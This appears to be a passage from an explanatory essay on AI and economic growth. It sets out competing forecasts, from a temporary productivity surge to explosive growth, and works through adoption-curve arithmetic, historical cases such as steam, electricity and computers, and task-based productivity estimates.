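# Whether the spread of AI brings a temporary surge in economic growth and then a higher steady rate

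## The question and the ideas it rests on

Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870. Economists and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how the spread of AI will affect growth. Some expect growth to rise for some years and then return to its old rate. Others expect it to settle at a higher rate. A third group thinks growth could keep accelerating until world output rises by 30% a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. This is usually called explosive growth.

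The present dispute developed between 2021 and 2023. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, concluded that economics gives no reason to dismiss growth of 30% a year this century. He put the chance of it at more than 10%, and at more than one in three if AI becomes able to do people's jobs for less money. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and called the odds of widespread automation and then explosive growth by 2100 "about even". The main argument for explosive growth is that an economy can use its own output to build more AI workers, which it cannot do with people. The idea was already some decades old. Erdil and Besiroglu recount that when Robin Hanson put machine intelligence into a standard growth model in 2001, growth in the model jumped from 4.3% a year to around 40%.

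Samuel Hammond replied that November, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up science and technology a great deal, but thinks it will reach the economy in a series of waves, each following a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off). Together, the waves give "a faster but ultimately temporary growth rate speed-up", after which the economy settles at a steady rate higher than the old one. He could not picture sustained growth of 30% a year, even with cheap fusion power and other breakthroughs in physical science.

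### Output, productivity and balanced growth

Output here means gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year, corrected for inflation. Economists commonly relate it to its inputs like this:

Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labour. The exponent α, commonly about one third, is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. A is total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of capital and labour.

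Suppose α is one third. An economy that doubles both its capital and its labour doubles its output. If it doubles only its capital, output rises by 26%. Doubling capital again adds another 26% but requires twice as many new machines. So a country with a fixed workforce cannot grow for long just by adding equipment, and A must eventually rise for growth to continue.

Nobody observes A directly. Statisticians measure output, capital and labour, and TFP growth is the part of output growth that changes in capital and labour don't explain. Hammond calls it a catch-all because it includes the effects of both new technology and better institutions.

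A balanced growth path is a state in which output per person and capital per person grow at the same constant rate, the balanced growth rate. Its size follows from the equation above. Write y for output per person and k for capital per person, so that y = A k^α. The growth rate of y is then the growth rate of A plus α times the growth rate of k. On the balanced path y and k both grow at the same rate g, which gives

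g = g_A + αg, and therefore g = g_A / (1 − α),

where g_A is the growth rate of TFP. With α at one third, TFP growth of 1.33% a year produces growth of 2% a year in output per person. The other two thirds of a point come from the extra capital that a richer economy can afford. An economy that saves a steady share of its income also tends to drift back to this path. If capital falls behind output, each year's saving is large relative to the existing stock, and capital catches up.

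How AI affects growth depends partly on what kind of invention it is. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) uses three tests for a general-purpose technology: firms adopt it widely, it prompts many further inventions, and it keeps improving. The electric dynamo passed all three. Factories saved energy by replacing the belts that drove their machinery with wires and motors. The change also let firms lay out the factory floor in new ways, which raised productivity again. Baily and colleagues find substantial evidence that generative AI, which produces text, images and code, is also a general-purpose technology.

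### A higher level or a higher rate

They contrast the dynamo with the light bulb. Cheap electric light let people see their work and reduced accidents, and productivity grew faster while workplaces were installing it. Once the bulbs were installed, lighting brought few further direct gains. Workers stayed more productive than before, but productivity growth returned to its earlier trend.

A level effect is a lasting rise in how much an economy produces, with growth returning to its earlier rate once output has reached the higher level. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself.

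Take two economies that each produce 100 and have been growing at 2% a year. The first gains 10% at a stroke and then carries on at 2%. The second gets no such gift, but its growth rate rises to 3% for good. After ten years the first produces 134.1 and the second 134.4, which no statistical office could tell apart. After fifty years the first has reached 296 and the second 438. (With no change at all, the figure would be 269.)

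In practice a 10% gain would arrive gradually. If it were spread evenly over ten years, the first economy would also grow at almost exactly 3% a year for that decade. Hammond's surge and a permanent acceleration would therefore look alike at the start, so ten years of faster growth are weak evidence that the faster rate will last.

A level effect can be large. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that, on one set of assumptions, cheap automation of 90% of tasks would raise output a hundredfold without permanently changing the growth rate. That one-time gain would average 31% a year if it took 17 years, but less than 5% a year if it took a century.

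### What 30% a year means

Compound growth makes the gap between these rates much wider than it sounds:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 25 years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (US output per person since 1870) | 35 years | 1.6 |
| 3% (roughly, world output today) | 23 years | 2.1 |
| 9.5% (China, 1979–2018) | 7.6 years | 9.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | about 700 |

The first row is per person and the others are totals, which include population growth. Against a gap this size the difference hardly matters.

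Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, describes US growth as stable at roughly 2% a year for 150 years, enough to make the average American about twenty times richer. At 30% a year, the same increase would take a little over eleven years. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during those 150 years. Several of them are general-purpose technologies, yet apparently none changed the long-run rate, as Jones writes in a passage that the Conversable Economist (2026) blog quotes. This record is awkward for optimists. One possible reading is that the country needed all of those inventions just to keep growing at 2%.

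China is the usual example of how fast a large economy can grow. Davidson gives its average as 9.5% a year over four decades, and Erdil and Besiroglu say growth of about 15% has happened, but only as a one-time event. But China was catching up and could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which the world as a whole cannot do.

Over a longer period, the figures Davidson uses show growth speeding up. Growth in world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. An observer in 1400 who ruled out growth far above past rates would have been wrong. The older figures are much less reliable than the modern ones, and Davidson gives the recent record more weight when forecasting the near future. Still, 150 years of steady growth do not prove that the rate can't change again.

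The two sides are also arguing about slightly different events. Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 30% in even a single year. Comparing output with its previous peak excludes rebounds from disasters. Hammond denies that 30% growth could be *sustained*. Two or three years of growth above 30%, followed by a slowdown, would meet their definition without contradicting his claim.

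### Where growth could end up

The first possible ending is a return to the old growth rate. In Jones's "business as usual" scenario, AI is the latest in a line of great ideas that keep growth at 2%, though he also thinks a real acceleration is distinctly possible. Daron Acemoglu's forecast is often the reference point for small effects. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports the forecast as less than 0.1 percentage points a year added to total factor productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and estimated 0.7 points. Both estimates cover only ten years, so neither settles what happens later. Economists who have looked further ahead have mostly predicted growth near the historical rate. In the survey Davidson relied on, the average forecast for growth in world output per person up to 2100 was 2.1%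 a year, but respondents weren't asked about advanced AI.

Hammond expects growth to settle at a higher constant rate, but gives no figure. *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, takes a similar middle position. That position also needs a claim about how much higher the rate will be, because the possible rates vary widely. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) works through a case in which machines can replace labour throughout production, land is the only input that can't be increased, and landowners receive 5% of income. Growth still settles at a constant rate, as Hammond expects, but α in the formula above is now 0.95 instead of one third. The same TFP growth that used to give 2% a year then gives about 27%, and the economy doubles every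 three years.

Both Davidson and the team of Erdil and Besiroglu defend the third ending, continued acceleration, as a serious possibility, though not a certainty. Jones and Tonetti take a position between the camps. In their simulations, growth speeds up for at least the next fifty years. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, the growth rate reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates the way the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060.

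Growth could also end up below today's rate, and several of the same people take that possibility seriously. Davidson finds stagnation "highly plausible" if AI falls short, because slower population growth means fewer new researchers while ideas are getting harder to find. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*, adds that past US growth came partly from trends that cannot continue forever, such as each generation getting more schooling than the last.

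Hammond argues in one passage of his essay that TFP grows by addition, gaining a similar amount each year rather than a similar percentage. If TFP goes from 100 to 102 to 104, it is growing at about 2% a year, but by the time it reaches 200 the same yearly gain is only 1%, and the rate keeps falling towards zero. This is hard to reconcile with a higher balanced growth rate, which by definition stays constant. Read strictly, additive growth would mean that living standards rise faster but their growth rate still falls.

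Informed people's forecasts of how AI will affect economic growth differ widely. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) compare five published futures for world output per person, ranging from a modest boost to an intelligence explosion (and, in one case, human extinction). They attribute the differences largely to whether forecasters expect artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any intellectual task a person can. AI researchers tend to expect it, while most economists do not, and the low estimates covered only the models of a few years ago.

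Growth forecasts depend on how capable AI is assumed to be. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) runs one model under three assumptions about AI progress and finds that GDP in 2030 would be 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI. In the last case, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year, half the threshold for explosive growth. But assumptions about AI's capabilities cannot fully explain why forecasts differ. Jones and Davidson both start from machines that can do every task a human can, yet Jones expects growth to accelerate slowly because the tasks not yet automated hold back all the others.

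## How gradual adoption raises productivity growth for a time

Any useful technology that people adopt gradually, not just AI, produces the kind of temporary surge in growth that Hammond describes, as the light bulb did. The height and length of the surge depend on how large the eventual gain is and how long adoption takes.

### One wave

Suppose TFP would grow at a steady rate g without the new technology. Let S(t) be the share of eventual users who have adopted it by year t, so that S climbs from 0 to 1. Let G be the natural logarithm of the final gain. If the technology eventually makes TFP 10% higher, G is ln 1.1, or 0.095. If it doubles TFP, G is ln 2, or 0.69. Then

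ln A(t) = constant + g·t + G·S(t)

For S, economists often use the logistic curve, the simplest sigmoid:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the year in which half of the eventual users have adopted, and k measures the speed of adoption. The curve suits a technology that people adopt by copying existing users. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to copy, and it slows again at the end because few people are left to switch. S rises at a rate of k·S·(1 − S) per year.

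The growth rate of TFP is the slope of ln A(t), which is

g + G·k·S·(1 − S)

The surge is the extra growth, G·k·S·(1 − S). It is close to zero when adoption is 1%, largest at 50%, and close to zero again at 99%. At 50%, S(1 − S) is one quarter, so the peak is G·k/4. S goes from 0 to 1 however fast adoption happens, so the extra growth added up over all the years is always G.

The number k is hard to picture. It is easier to ask how many years, T, adoption takes to go from 10% to 90%. On a logistic curve T is about 4.4/k, which makes the peak about 1.1·G/T. The table gives the peak in percentage points a year. (These are continuously compounded rates, a little lower than ordinary annual percentages when growth is fast.)

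| Final gain in TFP | 10 years from 10% to 90% | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Doubling | 7.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Ninefold | 24.1 | 12.1 | 6.0 |

A respectable invention that raises productivity by 10% over 20 years adds half a percentage point to annual growth at its peak, while one that doubles productivity over ten years adds 7.6 points. With a 2% trend, growth in the second case would peak at about 10% a year, close to China's average during its four decades of catching up with richer countries.

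If adoption takes ten years to go from 10% to 90%, the final gain must be about ninefold for growth to rise from a 2% trend to 30%, and growth then reaches 30% only for a moment. Keeping growth above 30% for three years takes nearly a twelvefold gain, and keeping it there for all ten years takes a gain of about 460-fold. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a hundredfold gain from automating 90% of tasks. With that gain, growth would just reach 30% if adoption took 21 years.

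A rise in TFP also makes new equipment more worthwhile. With α at one third, a 10% gain in TFP eventually raises output per person by about 15%. Firms need years to install the equipment, so this part of the surge comes late and makes the surge last longer. If capital adjusted immediately, a 4.4-fold gain in TFP would be enough for growth to briefly reach 30%, though output would still end up nine times as high.

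Hammond wrote in his essay for the Foundation for American Innovation that a more dramatic speed-up would also be shorter, because the economy would reach its new limit sooner. This is true only for a given total gain, G. Halving the adoption time, T, then doubles the peak of the surge and halves its length. If G doubles and T stays the same, the surge is twice as high and lasts just as long. So his argument limits how long growth can stay high only if something also limits the total gain.

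### Many waves

Hammond expects a series of sigmoids. If a new wave of size G, in log terms, starts every τ years, growth averages G/τ over the long run. A 22% gain (G = 0.2) every ten years gives 2% a year.

Long-run average growth does not depend on the speed of adoption, k. If people took up every invention twice as fast, growth would vary more around the same average. With a 22% wave every ten years and 20 years for each to spread, the waves overlap so much that growth stays within about a hundredth of a percentage point of 2%. With a 49% wave every 20 years and ten years for each to spread, growth swings between 4.4% and 0.4% but still averages 2%.

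America's steady 2% trend may itself consist of overlapping light-bulb effects. Baily and colleagues describe general-purpose technologies as a series of these effects, with each follow-on invention starting a new one. They conclude that the existing trend already contains the fading effects of earlier information technology (IT), including older kinds of AI, so generative AI must first offset their decline before it can push growth above the trend.

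For the long-run rate to rise, the waves have to get bigger or come more often. Raising it from 2% to 3% would take a 35% gain every ten years, or a 22% gain every six years and eight months. Baily and colleagues say the invention of a method of invention could do this. Their example is the compound microscope, which made research cheaper, and they find evidence that generative AI is another. The higher frequency also has to last. If AI brings forward thirty years of discoveries and the flow then returns to normal, the result is one very large wave and no lasting rise in the growth rate.

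### Forecasting the top of an S-curve

A sigmoid has a ceiling by definition, but usually nobody can calculate where it lies from a few years of data. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that early data contain plenty of information about the initial growth rate and almost none about what will eventually slow the process.

Suppose two technologies each need 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of their eventual users. One will eventually raise TFP by 10%, while the other will double it but reach half of its users nine years later than the first. When the smaller one has reached 10% of its users, each has raised TFP by about 1% and is adding about 0.2 points a year to growth, so economists could not tell them apart in national statistics. The difference becomes clear only around the time the smaller one's contribution to growth peaks at 0.5 points a year,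 when the larger one is adding 1.6.

Those two curves differ slightly from the start, but Sandberg and colleagues also construct a family of curves that grow exponentially up to half their ceiling and then begin to slow. Curves with ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5 are identical until the one with the lowest ceiling begins to slow, so even unlimited, perfectly accurate data from before that point could not distinguish them. Technology adoption may well resemble this case. The first users are enthusiasts, and if later users behave differently, data on the enthusiasts cannot be used to predict where adoption will stop.

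Forecasts from fitted S-curves also tend to put the turning point too early. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, each later forecast moved the estimated turning point later, until the real one arrived. They see the same bias in real forecasts. People have predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, but production has kept rising. One paper from July 2020 expected COVID-19 to peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total; by September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of forecasting methods, attributes the bias to the fitting procedure, which makes an S-curve flatten as early and as low as it can. It adds that some people trust no estimate of the ceiling made before the midpoint.

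Anyone who fits a sigmoid to the spread of AI and concludes that it is about to level off is probably predicting this too early. This doesn't show that growth has no ceiling, because an exponential curve would fit the same data. Hammond avoids this error by not predicting the height or date of his surge, but this also makes his forecast hard to check while growth is still rising.

### Why adoption takes so long

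In the classic 1957 study of adoption curves, the economist Zvi Griliches fitted logistic curves to the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed in each region, letting the starting date, speed and ceiling differ. Breeders had to develop hybrids suited to each growing area. They went first to large markets, such as Iowa, and reached much of the South years later, so part of what looked like slowness among farmers was a delay in supply. Once farmers could buy suitable seed, they switched faster and more completely where it was more profitable.

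Steam engines spread slowly because most of the economy had no reason to switch until better engines made steam power cheaper. James Watt patented his improved engine in 1769, yet water remained the cheaper source of power for many British users well into the nineteenth century. Nicholas Crafts's *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2003) reports that the coal needed for a given amount of power fell from about 30 pounds in the engines before Watt's to 12.5 in his own, 5 in the high-pressure engines of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 by the early twentieth. For a textile mill near Manchester, a year's steam power cost about £20 per horsepower in both 1800 and 1830, but £8 by 1870.

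Electric motors worked well much earlier in their history, and the delay came from factory buildings. The economic historian Paul David made American factories the standard example. In a steam-driven factory, machines had to stand where belts from a central engine could reach them. Factories gained from a new layout only when each machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, list its advantages: machines could stand in any order, materials moved more easily between them, and factories could have a single storey and lighter walls. An owner with a sound four-storey mill could get few of these advantages without a new building.

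Crafts returned to the subject in 2021, this time looking at AI. In *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, a University of Sussex summary of that research, he gives much the same causes for the lag between invention and productivity gains: the technology has to improve, businesses have to reorganise and people have to learn. According to the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025), AI's full effects are also likely to take time and require broad reorganisation.

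### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology also spend heavily on new procedures, training and data. Statisticians count the labour and capital used in this work but mostly miss the assets it creates, because firms don't sell them as products. Measured TFP therefore falls at first, even if true productivity doesn't. Later the uncounted assets help to make goods that statisticians do count, and measured TFP grows faster than true productivity. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

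If an economy that produces 100 a year moves 2% of its workers and machines into redesigning how it works, counted output drops to 98. Total inputs are unchanged, so measured TFP falls by 2%. After five years the economy has built an asset worth 10 that no accounts include. The workers and machines then return to their old jobs. If the asset yields 15% a year, output settles at 101.5 and measured TFP rises by 3.6%. The economy was never less efficient, and the lasting gain of 1.5 is an ordinary return on investment.

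The surge in official figures will therefore start later than the real one and look steeper. Flat productivity in the early years of AI is equally compatible with a large later gain and with no gain at all, so using the J-curve to predict a boom requires separate evidence that firms are building something valuable.

Some evidence of an early dip comes from American manufacturers that adopted AI before chatbots arrived. MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* describes work by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, who used census surveys of tens of thousands of companies in 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI lost 1.33 percentage points of productivity in the short run compared with similar firms. Over the four years between surveys, adopters tended to overtake the others in productivity and market share.

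Correcting for the fact that firms expecting large benefits adopt first raised the estimated short-run loss to around 60 points. This is 45 times the uncorrected estimate, so the true size is very uncertain, though both estimates show a loss. Some of the loss came from real disruption rather than gaps in the statistics. Older firms cut back on practices such as tracking production targets after they adopted AI, which accounted for nearly a third of their losses.

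### Steam, electricity and computers

Economic historians use growth accounting to measure how much a past technology added to growth. They multiply the growth of the relevant capital, such as steam engines, by that capital's share of national income, then add the productivity gains made in supplying it. Even a fast-growing technology contributes little at first because its share of income is small. British steam power per worker grew by 4.3% a year between 1760 and 1800, but steam engines earned only 0.1% of national income, so the new capital added just 0.004 percentage points to annual growth.

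Crafts estimates steam's total contribution to growth in British output per worker at 0.01 percentage points a year in 1760–1800 and 0.02 in 1800–1830. It rose to 0.20 in 1830–50 and peaked at 0.38 in 1850–70, about 80 years after Watt's engine, before falling to 0.21 in 1870–1910. These figures exclude spillovers, which are gains that other firms get without paying for them. Crafts thinks spillovers were negligible before 1850 but possibly substantial afterwards, which would make the peak higher.

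Steam's share of British power did follow an S-curve. In the horsepower figures that Crafts uses, steam rose from 6% of all steam, water and wind power in 1760 to 21% in 1800, 46% in 1830, 90% in 1870 and 98% in 1907. The rise from 10% to 90% took about 95 years. His estimates of steam's contribution to productivity growth add up to roughly 21 percentage points over the century and a half. If that gain had followed a logistic curve, the annual contribution would have risen and fallen gradually, peaking at 0.24 points in the early 1830s. The actual peak was higher and came a generation later. Steam did more than take over a fixed amount of work from waterwheels. Total power use grew 28-fold between 1830 and 1907, and railways used steam for work that waterwheels could not do.

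The railways are the clearest case of a surge in this record. Their capital per worker grew by 22.8% a year in 1830–50, and they added 0.16 percentage points to annual growth. In 1850–70 they added 0.26 points. After 1870 the investment boom subsided, and railway capital per worker grew by only 0.4% a year. Britain kept the benefit of the railways it had, but their contribution to growth fell to 0.07 points. This happened even though the network was still expanding and the railways' share of output, about 6%, was larger than ever before.

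Electricity raised growth sooner. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) estimates that it added 0.56 percentage points a year to American growth in 1899–1929 and 0.98 points in the 1920s alone, around 40 years after the first commercial power stations opened. TFP growth in manufacturing rose from 0.5% a year in 1899–1919 to 5.3% in 1919–29. Crafts relies on David and Gavin Wright, who compared industries and attributed 2.4 points of that growth to unit drive.

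Most of electricity's 0.98 points depends on this comparison. Without the spillovers from redesigned factories, electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls to about 0.3 points. Crafts himself later became more doubtful. With better data on 38 industries, Bakker and colleagues reject the claim that spillovers from electricity and other great inventions drove American productivity growth. They find gains in many industries at once, including farming and construction, and attribute them to an economy in which new firms could easily displace old ones.

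The surge from computers was the shortest and best documented. In *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2013) estimate that IT added 0.77 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in 1974–95, 1.50 in 1995–2004 and 0.64 in 2004–12. The pickup came roughly 15 years after the personal computer. Comparisons with steam slightly overstate computers' relative contribution because statisticians adjust computer prices for quality but not steam engine prices. Crafts estimates that this accounts for less than 0.2 points.

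It is less clear how much of the boom IT caused. Growth in output per hour rose by 1.5 percentage points in 1995, and Byrne and colleagues attribute about half of that directly to IT. Most of the rest was faster TFP growth in businesses that use IT but don't make it, which could reflect reorganisation around computers or something unrelated. The Conversable Economist quotes economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, who report estimates that IT added up to 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual TFP growth in the decade from the mid-1990s. The upper end of that range would be nearly all the TFP growth in that decade.

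### Whether growth stayed higher afterwards

| Economy and measure | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, TFP | 0.30% (1780–1831) | 0.75% (1831–73) | 0.75% (1873–99) |
| United States, TFP | 0.46% (1890–1920) | 1.89% (1920–70) | 0.64% (1970–2014) |
| United States, output per hour | 1.56% (1974–95) | 3.06% (1995–2004) | 1.56% (2004–12) |

Britain's TFP growth more than doubled after 1831 and held its new rate to the end of the century. Crafts finds at most a slight weakening in the trend, and steam's contribution to TFP growth fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. He therefore rejects some historians' claim that the fading of steam caused a late-Victorian slowdown. Steam never added more than 0.38 points a year and was adding only 0.21 by the end, so other inventions must have caused much of the lasting rise. Britain seems to have moved to a state in which new waves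 kept coming.

The American TFP figures in the table are Robert Gordon's, as reported by Bakker and colleagues. In these figures, TFP growth surged for fifty years and then fell back to a rate not far above its old one. The surge left TFP about twice as high as it would have been on the earlier trend. Growth in output per person was much steadier, partly because working hours fell in the decades when productivity rose fastest. Gordon links the surge to a cluster of great inventions, including electricity and the internal combustion engine. Bakker and colleagues attribute just under 40% of TFP growth in 1899–1941 to that cluster. They find that TFP growth climbed more gradually, from an average of 1.3% a year in that period to 2.21% in 1960–73. On either account, fast growth continued for decades after factories were electrified before it ended.

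After the computer boom, growth in output per hour returned to exactly its earlier rate. Nine years of faster growth had left output per hour about 14% above the old trend. Later revisions barely change the pattern. For the same periods, Sichel gives growth of 1.58% before the boom, 3.16% during it and 1.67% after it. The financial crisis cannot explain the end of the boom, because the slowdown began before the recession, as the San Francisco Fed's *The Recent Rise and Fall of Rapid Productivity Growth* points out.

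Byrne and colleagues find that chip technology kept advancing quickly after 2004, and that official price statistics probably understated how quickly. IT still supplied more than a third of productivity growth in that period. But this progress only kept growth at its ordinary rate, partly because much IT hardware manufacturing had moved abroad.

Byrne and colleagues nonetheless doubted that the IT revolution was over. They note that electrification gave America about a decade of fast productivity growth, then a slowdown, then another pickup. Their baseline forecast in 2013 was that output per hour would grow 1.8% a year. In a more optimistic scenario, in which faster progress in IT set off innovation elsewhere, it would grow about 2.5% a year, only slightly above the average of 2.25% since 1889.

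## The view that growth returns to its old rate

After the computer boom, American productivity growth fell back to its earlier rate. The simplest forecast for AI is that this will happen again. AI makes some tasks cheaper, firms adopt it over a couple of decades, and productivity grows faster while they do. A company that cuts the cost of handling invoices by 15% keeps that saving every year, but the saving raises its productivity only once. Once every firm has adopted AI, growth depends on whatever drove it before.

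On this view, a bigger saving from AI raises the level of output more, and growth still returns to its old rate. Most people who hold the view also expect the saving to be modest, but that is a separate claim and rests on different evidence.

### Acemoglu's formula

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, supplied the standard arithmetic in a paper first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a version of a result called Hulten's theorem:

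TFP gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

If tasks that make up 5% of all costs become 15% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 0.75% less, and the workers and machines this frees can produce about 0.75% more. The formula is accurate only for small changes. A very large saving changes how much firms spend on each task, so the original 5% is no longer the right weight.

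Acemoglu builds each half of the formula from two numbers:

- Share affected: 19.9% of output comes from tasks exposed to AI, and 23% of those are worth automating within ten years. That makes 4.6%.
- Cost saving: AI saves 27% of labour costs, and labour is 57% of the cost of these tasks. That makes 15.4%.

Multiplying the two gives a TFP gain of 0.7% over ten years, or 0.07 percentage points a year. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, trace the 23% to a study of computer vision, which found that at current costs American firms would profit from automating only that fraction of suitable tasks. They trace the 27% to the average of two experiments, one on customer service (14%) and one on professional writing (40%).

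Acemoglu then lowers the result to less than 0.53%, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and he expects smaller savings where a good decision depends heavily on context. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) quotes his comment that half a percent in ten years is "better than zero" but disappointing compared with the industry's promises.

### The Penn Wharton projection

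Acemoglu calculated a total for ten years. In September 2025, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, used his method to project a year-by-year path. The group's paper, Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, begins by doubling Acemoglu's estimate of exposure to AI, from 20% of labour income to 40%.

Both economists use the ratings that Eloundou and colleagues produced in 2023 of how much of each task AI could do. Acemoglu counts only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work. Arnon also counts tasks where it could do between 50% and 90%, and weights them at 70%. He thinks Acemoglu misread the scale. Eloundou and colleagues gave these tasks a score of 0.5, which Acemoglu took to mean that AI could do half the work, but they had defined the category as 50–90%. The factor of two therefore comes from different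 interpretations of the ratings, not from new evidence about AI.

Like Acemoglu, Arnon assumes that 23% of the exposed work will be worth automating, which amounts to just under 10% of GDP. He expects this to reach about 15% of GDP over two decades, because exposed sectors are growing faster than the rest of the economy and more tasks will become worth automating. He starts with labour savings of 25%, roughly the average in seven studies, and assumes they will rise to 40% over the coming decades. With Acemoglu's figure of 57% for labour's share of costs, the starting values give a total gain of 1.3% and the later ones give 3.4%.

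The last ingredient is an adoption curve. Arnon combines the histories of the personal computer, the internet, the smartphone and cloud computing. In each case 40–50% of workers were using the technology ten years after its first mass-market product, and adoption then slowed sharply. Multiplying the eventual gain by the share of adopters produces the rise and fall that any sigmoid produces:

| Year | AI's addition to annual TFP growth (percentage points) |
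|---|---|
| 2025 | 0.01 |
| 2027 | 0.09 |
| 2030 | 0.18 |
| 2032 (peak) | 0.2 |
| End of the 2030s | 0.1 |
| Once adoption is complete | just under 0.04 |

Output would be 1.5% higher in 2035 than it would have been without AI, nearly 3% higher in 2055 and 3.7% higher in 2075. In an economy growing at 2% a year, growth would rise to about 2.2% in the best year, a change too small to distinguish from normal fluctuations in GDP.

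### The lasting 0.04 points

Growth in this projection settles slightly above its old rate. The sectors most exposed to AI, such as software and professional services, already have faster TFP growth than the rest of the economy. Arnon expects AI to increase their share of the economy, which would raise average TFP growth.

Suppose these sectors make up 25% of the economy and their TFP grows at 2.5% a year, while TFP elsewhere grows at 0.5%. Average TFP growth is then 1%. If their share rises to 27%, the average rises to 1.04%, even though TFP grows no faster in any sector.

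OECD economists quoted by the Conversable Economist point out that sectors with faster productivity growth have historically tended to shrink as a share of GDP, as farming did, because their prices fall and they need fewer workers. Whether a sector's share shrinks depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If legal advice becomes 10% cheaper and people buy 5% more of it, spending on it falls by 5.5%. If they buy 20% more, spending rises by 8%.

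Arnon can point to the long rise in the share of software and professional services in the economy. But people did most of the work during that rise, and AI could lower prices in these sectors much faster than before. If their share instead fell from 25% to 23%, the lasting effect in the example would be minus 0.04 points. The effect could therefore be positive or negative. It matters little for the next twenty years, but it accounts for nearly all of the gain that Arnon projects between 2055 and 2075.

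### Why other estimates are higher

Haskel and Corrado cite published estimates that AI will add between 0.12 and 3.5 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth over the next decade. They note that most of the studies use some form of task accounting. The estimates therefore differ mainly because of their inputs.

| Estimate | Exposed to AI | Share of that put to use | Saving | Added growth, points a year |
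|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | 20% | 23% | 27% of labour cost | 0.07 (TFP) |
| Arnon, US | 40% | 23%, rising | 25% of labour cost, rising to 40% | about 0.15 to 2035 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% of labour cost | 0.68 (TFP) |
| OECD economists, US and UK | 10–80%, depending on sector | 30% to about 60% of firms by 2034 | 30% of all costs | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) |

Aghion and Bunel get almost ten times Acemoglu's result from the same formula. Their figure for exposure is three times his, their share worth automating is 2.2 times his, and their saving is 1.5 times his. Exposure makes the biggest difference and is their least secure input. They take 60% from a study that rated the abilities each job needs, while two studies that rated individual tasks put exposure close to 20%. With 20% and their other inputs unchanged, their result would be 0.23 points a year.

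Aghion and Bunel have a better case on the share of tasks worth automating. Acemoglu's 23% reflects the cost of computer vision at one moment, and applying it for ten years assumes that AI gets no cheaper. They note that if costs fall by 22% a year, in line with the recent trend in computing, about half of suitable tasks become worth automating within a decade, and if costs fall by 50% a year, about 80% do. To estimate the saving, they also include an experiment in which programmers gained 56%, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was so narrow.

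In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2025) take an average gain of 30% from the three most precise experiments and apply it to all costs, whereas Acemoglu applies his to labour alone. They reason that a worker who finishes sooner also frees the computer and the office. This choice alone raises their estimate by about three quarters. They also report labour productivity, which includes the effect of the extra equipment that firms install as TFP rises. Their top figure of 1.3 points is about 0.9 in TFP terms.

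They replace the fixed 23% with three S-shaped adoption paths, one based on electricity, one on computers and the internet, and one on mobile phones. The two faster paths also assume more capable AI. Gains differ between countries because of adoption and what each economy produces. The five most exposed sectors, including finance and professional services, make up about a quarter of the American economy but around 15% in Japan, Italy and Germany. Japan and Italy gain 0.2–0.8 points a year.

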